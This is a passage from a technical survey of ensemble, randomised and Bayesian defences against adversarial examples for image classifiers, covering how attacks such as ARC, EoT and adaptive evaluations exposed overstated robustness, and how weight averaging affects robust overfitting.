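5. Move on to the next member, and repeat the whole pass for a fixed number of steps.

Step 4 checks the quantity the attacker cares about instead of the average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all members are linear and classify an image correctly, ARC will find a perturbation that fools at least one of them whenever one exists. It may not find the worst one, and the proof doesn't cover neural networks, so ARC's scores are still upper bounds.

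They trained BAT pairs on several datasets and tested them under ℓ∞ attacks, with ε = 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere.

| Dataset and network | Single network, adversarial training (PGD) | BAT pair, adapted PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
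| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the pair was less robust than its first member alone. The ResNet-20 score of 40.7% is close to 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41.1%, which is the accuracy the pair would have if the second network always failed under attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and measured accuracy with ARC, using only the first network was always best.

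They also drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, which diversifies members' non-robust features. Each member kept about 87% accuracy against attacks made on another member. If an attacker could fool only one member at a time, the ensemble would score about 58% (two thirds of 87%). At ε = 8/255, it scored 43.4% under adapted PGD and 14.9% under ARC. So for most images, some perturbation fools most of the members at once, even though attacks designed for one member rarely fool another.

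### When randomising can help, and by how much

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers beats both of them. Under attack, every image falls into one of five cases:

| What the attacker can do | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Fool neither member | 0 |
| Fool only the first | $\alpha_1$ |
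| Fool only the second | $\alpha_2$ |
| Fool both with the same perturbation | 1 |
| Fool either, but never both with the same perturbation | the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ |

Randomising has an advantage only in the last case. Let $q$ be the share of images in that case, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' own error rates under attack. A random choice beats both members if and only if

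$$q>|\eta_1-\eta_2| .$$

If $q > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$, the best probabilities are 1/2 each, and the error rate is $\frac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$. This is $\frac12(q-|\eta_1-\eta_2|)$ lower than the better member's error rate. For two equally robust members with $q$ equal to 10% of the images, the gain is 5 percentage points. Otherwise, the defender can do no better than to use one member all the time.

The result applies to any two classifiers and any kind of perturbation, and it puts a limit on the gain. The error rate under attack can never be lower than

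$$\min\left\{\tfrac12\max(\eta_1,\eta_2),\;\min(\eta_1,\eta_2)\right\}.$$

Two members with 50% robust accuracy each can therefore reach at most 75%, and only if they are vulnerable on exactly the same images but never to the same perturbation. If they are vulnerable on entirely different images, $q$ is zero and picking between them at random averages their accuracies, which gives 50% again.

This explains why BAT failed. Its second network never trains on attacks against itself, so an attacker can fool it on essentially every image and $\eta_2$ is 1. With $\eta_1$ at 58%, as in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, the pair's robust accuracy can be at most 50%, below the reported 55%. The reported best weights, 0.9 and 0.1, were also suspect, because that split can never be the only optimum for two members.

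Making $q$ large is difficult because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag propose a boosting algorithm called BARRE that trains members specifically for random selection. They report that it is about as robust as adversarial training and MRBoost, the deterministic boosting method, so the main claimed benefit is that predictions take a fraction of the computation. Their comparison also shows that a larger single network can match MRBoost in both robustness and computation.

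### Random ensembles under standard attacks

Some random defences were tested less rigorously than BAT. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) builds each network by drawing every layer at random from one of $M$ trained copies. With $L$ layers, this gives $M^L$ possible networks while storing only $M$ copies of each layer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, the ResNet-50 version had 70.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.4% for an ordinary network. However, they computed the attack on one sampled network and averaged the predictions of ten newly sampled ones, so the score measures how well attacks transfer between samples. Attacking 15 sampled networks lowered the accuracy to 60.2%. The attack also took only ten steps of size ε/10, the same setting that had made ADP look more robust than it was.

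An earlier case gave reason to distrust such scores. Athalye and colleagues had used EoT to defeat a defence that resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had tested it against a small set of fixed resizing patterns and called a broader attack computationally impossible.

Tests by Boytsov and colleagues, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, show how automatic attacks can fail on random ensembles. Their three-model ensemble reached 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, partly because each model had a small denoising network in front of it, which they trained for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. This setup severely masked the gradients, although they had added no component designed to hide them.

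Random selection hid the denoiser's gradient masking by making Square Attack, which uses no gradients, much less effective. A single ResNet-18 with the denoiser kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks but only 1% under Square Attack. A random ensemble of three such networks kept 74% under Square Attack but only 3% under an adaptive attack that bypassed the denoiser. Square Attack chooses its next step by comparing the results of successive queries, and the comparison is probably unreliable when each query may go to a different network.

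Without the denoiser, the results depended on how similar the members were. Plain PGD reduced accuracy to almost zero for three ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. This surprised Boytsov and colleagues, because PGD does not average gradients, and each gradient may come from a different member. They attribute the result to the shared architecture, which let the attack find perturbations that worked on all three.

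They then combined a ResNet-152, a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer, and adversarially trained all three at one of three budgets. The attacks below all use ε = 8/255.

| Training budget | Average member, PGD | Random ensemble, PGD | Random ensemble, AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD made the mixed ensembles look much more robust than their members. AutoAttack with EoT gave scores slightly below the members' average, so these ensembles show no sign of a gain from randomising. The tests used 500 images, which leaves a margin of error of about five points either way. AutoAttack's EoT version also works with averages over the members, so even the last column may be too high because of the weakness that ARC exploits. Users have to select the EoT version themselves, because the standard version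 only prints a warning when it detects a random model, and Boytsov and colleagues call that warning easy to miss.

### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Training updates a prior distribution on the data to give a posterior. To classify an image, the method samples many sets of weights from the posterior and averages the resulting class probabilities. It is therefore an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, unlike a randomised ensemble, which uses one member per input.

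Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for neural networks. The most accurate sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Larger networks need approximations that require less computation, such as variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, or Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each prediction.

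Carbone and colleagues (2020) argued that, with unlimited training data, the average gradient of a Bayesian network vanishes on the data, so gradient attacks would have no gradient to follow. Both they and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) reported 97.0% accuracy under PGD on MNIST for networks sampled with HMC. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) corrected the published code and measured 2.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD. For a network trained with variational inference, accuracy fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.1%.

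They found three main errors in the original attack:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, when it should have used the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction.
- Very large class scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.
- The code applied the softmax function twice, because the networks already output probabilities and the standard loss function converts its input to probabilities again.

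All the earlier papers Feng and colleagues examined contained the last error. The researchers do not dispute the theory for unlimited data, but they conclude that it doesn't explain how real networks behave.

They also trained new Bayesian networks with four inference methods and attacked them with PGD using ten weight samples per step. This table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

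| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference over weights | 94.8% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference over functions | 93.5% | 5.2% |

Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between the Bayesian and ordinary networks, at this budget or at smaller ones. The sampled networks all learn from the same ordinary images, so they probably share many non-robust features. The re-evaluation covers only the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust, not methods that add adversarial training to them.

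Another claim was that a Bayesian network could at least detect adversarial examples, because it should be less certain about them. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5% and random rejection scores 50%. On CIFAR-10, an attack that first caused an error and then lowered the network's uncertainty reduced the scores of all three Bayesian methods to about 20%, which means the detector mostly rejected the clean images and kept the attacked ones.

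## Why have several ensemble defences looked stronger than they were?

ADP looked robust because the first attack on it stopped too early. BAT also looked robust, but ARC later showed that the first attack on it had followed the wrong loss. Some other ensembles scored well because the step that combines their members hid the gradients an attack needs.

### How combining models hides gradients

A gradient-based attack uses the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of every step between the pixels and the loss, so one step with a derivative of zero makes the whole gradient zero. Several common ways of combining models contain such a step.

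One cause is a saturated output, where rounding sets the gradient to zero. This can happen with the cross-entropy loss. For example, the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a raw output $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to exactly 1 at $z=20$. Taking logarithms afterwards causes a further problem, because the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to 0 is minus infinity.

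A majority vote changes only when some member changes its prediction, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. If the ensemble instead sorts its members' scores and keeps one, the gradient passes only through the member that supplied that score, which may be a different member at the next attack step. Low-precision networks round their weights or internal signals to a few levels (four for 2 bits), so a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing. Random noise on the input makes each gradient specific to one draw of the noise.

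None of these steps removes the adversarial examples. An attacker can average the members' outputs instead of counting their votes, and average gradients over many draws of the noise (EoT). For rounding, Athalye and colleagues proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function to compute the gradient. The attacker then tests the altered image on the unmodified defence.

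### Weak defences stay weak in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much.
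- The specialists+1 ensemble joins one network that knows all ten classes with 20 networks that each know only some of them. Disagreement is a sign of an attack.
- The third combination joins three published detectors of adversarial examples and rejects an image if any of them objects.

Such attacks can be simple. To attack the three detectors, He et al. built a single classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, which scores highest whenever any detector flags the input. An ordinary attack on this classifier that targets any other class then fools the original classifier and all three detectors at once.

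Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, so they compared defences by the average ℓ2 size of the change an attack needed.

| Defence | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

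The combined squeezing defence on CIFAR-10 seems weaker than its colour reduction alone, but this is probably an artefact of the search for adversarial images. An image that passes the combined test should usually also fool the model when its colours are reduced, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed the smallest changes that work. Rounding colours removes the gradient, so the search had to rely on chance at that step.

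He and colleagues describe all these changes as small. That is fair for the three detectors, where a change of 0.18 is about a third of the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. It is less convincing for feature squeezing on MNIST, where the attacker needed more than three times the original change. But colour reduction accounted for most of that gain, and combining it with smoothing added only 23%.

They also measured how often an attack on one detector fooled another. Attacks on either of two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added very little to the combination. Attacks on the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

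### Error-correcting codes

In 2019 Verma and Swami proposed an ensemble whose members learn different tasks. Each class gets a codeword, a string of bits, and each member learns to predict one bit. For a new image, the ensemble collects the predicted bits and picks the class with the nearest codeword. If every pair of codewords differs in at least $\theta$ positions, the ensemble can absorb

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\theta-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

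wrong members. With 16 members and $\theta=8$, it can absorb three, and an attacker who fools the right four can change the answer.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, close to the standard budget of 8/255, and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues, who re-evaluated this defence and twelve others in 2020, took the 40% figure as a clear sign of gradient masking. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than the 10% expected from guessing.

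The implementation made the defence look stronger than it was. Each member's output went through a sigmoid, the decoder took a logarithm of the result and applied a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss on the difference between raw scores. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted success at any step instead of only the last.

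Error-correcting output codes may still have some value. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, point out that the members of the original ensemble were in groups of four that shared most of their layers. They trained 16-member ensembles with different amounts of sharing and recorded the lowest accuracy across several adapted attacks at ε = 0.031. Accuracy was 1.4% with members in groups of four, 7.1% in pairs, and 26.4% with fully separate members, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary ensemble of 16 networks.

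Separate members also make a much larger model, so sharing isn't the only difference between these ensembles. The 26.4% is still far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues got from one adversarially trained network. The attacks in this comparison all use gradients, so adding a gradient-free attack would be useful.

Their results also show that removing the members' softmax functions can weaken an attack. PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced the ordinary 16-network ensemble to 0.4% accuracy, but the same attack without the softmax functions left it at 61.3%, probably because the sum of 16 networks' raw scores is large enough to saturate the cross-entropy. Changing the loss as well brought accuracy back to about zero.

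### Low-precision members

EMPIR (Sen et al., 2020) takes a majority vote of three networks: one with full precision, one with 2-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and one with 2 bits for both. The vote and the rounding both block gradients, although the developers' code already included an approximate gradient for the rounding.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. This loss doesn't match the defence exactly, because fooling two of the three networks is enough to win the vote, but the loss also targets the third. They tried this attack only as a first step, but it cut accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

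EMPIR's original evaluation reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 attack steps at ε = 0.1. A later evaluation found about 1.5% at ε = 0.031. Every change allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so EMPIR's accuracy at the larger budget should be no higher than that.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more ambitious design appeared in August 2024. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed robustness close to the best on CIFAR-10, and better than the best on CIFAR-100, without any adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. The defence uses one network, a ResNet-152 that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and makes an ensemble out of it in three steps:

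1. Make four copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. Add random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, scale the copies back up, and feed them to the network together as one stack.
2. Attach a small linear classifier to each of many layers inside the network, so that each layer makes its own prediction.
3. Combine these predictions with an algorithm called CrossMax.

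The second step is based on an experiment with 128 attacked images. Attacks on the final prediction barely harmed most of the earlier layers' predictions, and attacks on one layer mainly affected nearby layers. But the experiment measured how well attacks transfer between layers, and a single change to an image may still fool enough layers at once, as happened with DVERGE's members.

CrossMax tries to stop one overconfident layer from deciding the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest value that any layer now gives it. For each class it then keeps the median, or the third highest value in the released code. In this example an attacker has pushed layer 3 strongly towards "dog":

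| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted | Ship, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −9 |
| Combined | 3.7 (average) | 6.0 (average) | 0.3 (average) | 0 (median) | −1 (median) | −2 (median) |

A plain average picks "dog", while CrossMax correctly picks "cat". The example also shows how CrossMax blocks gradients. Layers 1 and 2 both rank "cat" first, so its combined score stays at exactly 0, with zero gradient, until one of them ranks another class first. The score for "dog" depends on layer 2 alone, so an attack that tries to raise it gets no gradient from the other two layers.

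Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for random models. Combining three such networks from separate training runs gave about 72% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, the figures were 78% and 51%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best models then on RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 results used only 128 test images, so the margin of error is seven or eight points either way, more than the claimed lead of about 4 points.

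They also argued that CrossMax was very unlikely to be masking gradients. Part of their evidence was an ablation on an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Applying both subtractions in the right order gave 22% accuracy at ε = 4/255, and every other variant gave 4% or less. This is weak evidence either way, because a step that hid gradients would also raise the measured accuracy.

The most persuasive argument was that following the network's gradients from a plain grey image towards a class such as "apple" produced an image that looked like an apple to a person. Ordinary networks produce noise in this test, while many robust networks produce recognisable shapes.

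### The adaptive evaluation

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained single networks with the released code and found two warning signs that existing tests could have revealed.

The first reason was a jagged loss surface, with sharp spikes that trap a gradient attack. The spikes appeared in a plot of the loss on a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other at a right angle to it. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, although a large local minimum remained.

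The second came from a unit test for attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should succeed on every image. The original evaluation's attack succeeded on only 60%, so its failures against the unmodified defence were not evidence of robustness.

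Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. In the main step, they computed the attack on a copy of the network that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, then transferred the result to the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
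| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more EoT draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two separate attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An attack on a substitute did far better than a direct attack, which is a sign of masking, just as it is when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. The last row includes a second attack, from an independent evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. It starts with three times the permitted budget to find a promising direction, then shrinks the change to the permitted size. By itself, it left accuracy at 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The close agreement between attacks from two separate groups is good evidence that the true robustness is low. The 100 images are too few to give an exact figure, but the drop from AutoAttack's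 result is far larger than the sampling error.

Recognisable gradients were a poor guide to robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust networks often have them, but so can networks that are not robust. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had recognisable gradients without being robust.

### The evaluators' own mistake

The first version of this evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its change to 8/255 relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. In Fort's reproduction, the total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to hide the image under noise.

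Fort reported the bug in December 2024 and the evaluators acknowledged it within days. The table above comes from their corrected version. They now save the final images to disk and check them with a separate script that runs only the original defence.

Fort also defends the method in the note, reporting a preliminary result that a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues could not test the strongest models from the original paper because neither the models nor their training code were public. A larger version may well be more robust than the one they measured at 13.6%, but 20% is less than half of the 48% first claimed.

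Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors, because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most people gave the same answers as the network, labelling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two images and a restricted choice of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own perturbations were interpretable and others did not seem to be. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, which suggests that this effect explains only a small part of the gap.

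### What to check when a paper claims a gain

Most of these failures left traces that a reader could have found in the original results. A paper that claims robustness from an ensemble should include:

- Accuracy at very large budgets. The curve should fall steadily to the level of guessing. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a published single-network defence that kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 70.0% at 16/255. AutoAttack left 39% at the smaller budget.
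- An attack on a simplified copy of the ensemble, with averages in place of votes, sorting or rounding, and also a direct attack on the full defence. Either can be the stronger one, so the lowest score counts.
- Evidence that the attack converged. For random defences this includes the number of EoT draws, and Zhang and colleagues needed about 100.
- Single-step, gradient-free and transferred attacks, all of which should do worse than the main attack. In one of Gomes's tests, a single network had 77% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0% under PGD.
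- An attack designed for the way the ensemble combines its members, since AutoAttack alone is not enough. Yu and colleagues showed this for averaged outputs.
- A test of the attack itself on a model that is known to be vulnerable, such as the unit test above.
- A separate check of the size of every perturbation against the original image. Low scores need this as much as high ones do.
- A single adversarially trained network of the same total size, under the same attacks and on the same images. The test set should be large enough that the claimed gain exceeds the margin of error.

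## What is gained by combining the models from a single training run?

A single training run produces a slightly different network at every step, because each step changes the weights. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 391 steps, so 200 epochs produce about 78,000 networks. A developer normally keeps one of them, but can instead combine several by averaging their outputs or their weights. In adversarial training, averaging the weights has raised robust accuracy by under 1 to over 7 percentage points, depending mostly on the baseline, and it adds almost no computation to training.

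### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

A snapshot ensemble averages the outputs of copies of a network saved during one training run. Huang and colleagues proposed the original method in 2017. In it, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, repeatedly falls to a low value and then jumps back up. During each fall the network settles near a local minimum of the loss, and the developer saves a copy. The jump then pushes the network towards another minimum.

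Weight averaging produces a single network. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps a running mean of the weights at the end of each epoch. If $\theta_n$ is the $n$th set of weights, the update is

$$\bar\theta_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar\theta_{n-1}+\frac{1}{n}\,\theta_n .$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) usually updates after every training step and gives recent weights more influence:

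$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

The decay rate τ is slightly below 1, often 0.999. The table shows one weight over four updates, with τ = 0.9 to make the effect visible.

| Update | Current weight | Running mean (SWA) | EMA, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.026 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.053 |

Both averages move less than the weight itself. After four updates, the starting value still makes up 73% (0.9³) of the EMA. This large share is a problem early in training, when the weights are poor. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, therefore replace τ at step $t$ with the smaller of τ and $t/(t+c)$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c=10$, the first update takes 91% of its value from the newest weights, and the decay rate then rises to τ.

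Many networks rescale their internal signals with means and standard deviations measured on the training data. These statistics do not fit the averaged weights, so the developer has to measure them again after averaging. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* that unaltered images work about as well as attacked ones for this step, which saves the computation needed to generate new attacks.

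### When an averaged network behaves like an ensemble

Averaging weights approximates averaging outputs if the networks are close together in weight space. Suppose $\bar\theta=\sum_t\beta_t\theta_t$, where the shares $\beta_t$ add up to 1. A first-order expansion around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\sum_t\beta_t f(\theta_t)-f(\bar\theta)\approx\nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\sum_t\beta_t\,(\theta_t-\bar\theta)=0 .$$

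The remaining error grows with the square of the distances between the networks. For example, let $f(\theta)=\theta^2$. For weights of 1.0 and 1.2, the average output is 1.22 and the output of the average weight is 1.21. For weights of 1 and −1, the average output is 1 and the output of the average weight is 0. (Networks from separate runs are usually far apart, and combining them requires other techniques, such as searching a path between them.)

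Wang and Wang prove that the first-order error vanishes only if the weight average and the output average give each network the same share. An EMA of the weights therefore approximates an output ensemble in which older networks have smaller shares, but not necessarily one in which all networks have equal shares.

Diversity is an unlikely source of robustness here, because consecutive networks from one run should share most of their weaknesses, and Wang and Wang found that their outputs became more alike as training went on. The gain from averaging seems to come mainly from reducing a kind of overfitting that occurs in adversarial training.

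### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers can usually train a network for as long as they like, because its loss on test images keeps falling or levels off. But when Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and then fell by 8 points, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

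| Dataset and attack budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on a separate validation set. Rice and colleagues found that this matched the gains of almost all the newer training algorithms. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. When they continued TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They used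 the test set to choose the best versions, so the peak accuracies are slightly optimistic, but that can't explain drops of 7 or 8 points.

A shortage of data probably explains why the best network can appear well before training ends. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compares runs with and without 20 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The best network appeared around epoch 87 of 400 without the synthetic images and at the end of training with them, and early stopping made little difference when they were used.

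### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

Averaging weights may help because averaged weights tend to lie in a flatter part of the loss surface, where a small shift between the training loss and the test loss does less harm. It may also help because the average still includes the best networks for a while after training has passed them. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that an averaged network held its higher accuracy for about 25 epochs, so early stopping was less likely to miss the peak.

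But the protection is temporary. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that averaged networks still overfit, because older weights count for less and less in an exponential moving average. With a decay rate of τ = 0.999 and 391 steps per epoch, networks more than ten epochs old make up only 2% of the average, so the average overfits once all the recent networks have.

*MEAT* (2024) proposes taking the median of each weight across the saved networks. It argues that overfitting produces more unusually large or small weights, which a median discards but a mean only dilutes.

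Wang and Wang found that averaging weights stopped helping once the learning rate fell below a certain value. At that point each step barely changes the network, so the average and the latest network are nearly the same. They got better results by lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden drops. Rice and colleagues had found that, without averaging, gradual schedules gave lower peak robustness than sudden drops and still overfitted. The best schedule therefore seems to depend on whether the developer averages the weights.

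### How much robustness averaging adds

Gowal and colleagues made the most careful comparison, applying early stopping both with and without averaging. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Averaging added 1.41 points to a baseline of 50.8%. With 500,000 extra training images, it added 0.73 points to a baseline of 58.4%. The smaller gain with more data fits the overfitting explanation. Across ten runs, each baseline had a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points, so both gains are probably real.

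Wang and Wang reported much larger gains from self-ensemble adversarial training (SEAT), which is ordinary adversarial training with an EMA of the weights. They also compared it with two output ensembles of separately trained networks, one containing five TRADES networks with different penalty strengths and the other combining four training methods. The scores below are averages over five trials at ε = 8/255.

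| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.3% | 44.4% | 87.3% | 48.2% |
| TRADES | 83.9% | 48.2% | 85.1% | 52.2% |
| Outputs of four methods | 85.4% | 46.2% | 87.1% | 49.4% |
| Outputs of five TRADES networks | 83.6% | 49.2% | 86.0% | 53.2% |
| SEAT | 83.7% | 51.3% | 86.4% | 55.7% |

SEAT beat both output ensembles with one training run and one forward pass. The ensemble of five TRADES networks scored only a point higher than one of them alone, and the mixed ensemble was less robust than its best member.

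The gain of about 7 points over ordinary adversarial training is less convincing, because the baseline looks weak. The baseline ResNet-18 had 48.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the same architecture had 50.95% in the MRBoost experiments. Wang and Wang also gave SEAT its own learning rate schedule, so some of the gain may not come from averaging.

The ResNet-18 result is also slightly inconsistent. The reported accuracy is 51.3% under AutoAttack but 50.9% under one of its four component attacks, and accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under any one of its components. The exact figure is therefore uncertain by about half a percentage point. Accuracy under Square Attack was 57.8%, well above accuracy under the gradient attacks, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

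Hwang and colleagues put the average back into training. Their method starts from a network that has already had 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It then works as follows:

1. Train for one epoch and add the weights after every step to an average over the last four epochs.
2. Replace the network's weights with this average.
3. Test the new network on attacked training images, and make those it gets wrong three times as likely to appear in the next epoch.
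4. Repeat.

Step 2 is meant to match the training attacks to the final model, as joint adversarial training does, but without making the members weak. The network being trained is the average, so the attacks always target a model very close to the final one.

Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.8% to 58.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 56.2% to 60.6% for a Wide ResNet. Under 10-step PGD, the ResNet-18 had 53.0% accuracy with ordinary adversarial training, 56.1% with averaging alone, and 58.6% with averaging and the hard examples, so nearly half of its gain came from the hard examples. A 1,000-step attack lowered the 58.6% only to 58.1%, so the attack had converged. The networks were not tested with AutoAttack, and the reported results are for the best version of each network found during training. I expect the gain to be smaller under AutoAttack.

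### Averaging in fast adversarial training

Fast adversarial training saves time by replacing multi-step PGD with a single gradient step from a random starting point. It can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, which is more sudden than robust overfitting. After some epochs, the single-step attack stops fooling the network, the network learns nothing useful from it, and accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero.

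Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, tested whether an EMA prevents this. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the accuracy of the best and last versions under AutoAttack.

| Training | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step training | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| With an ordinary EMA | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| With a variable decay rate | 46.6% | 46.6% |

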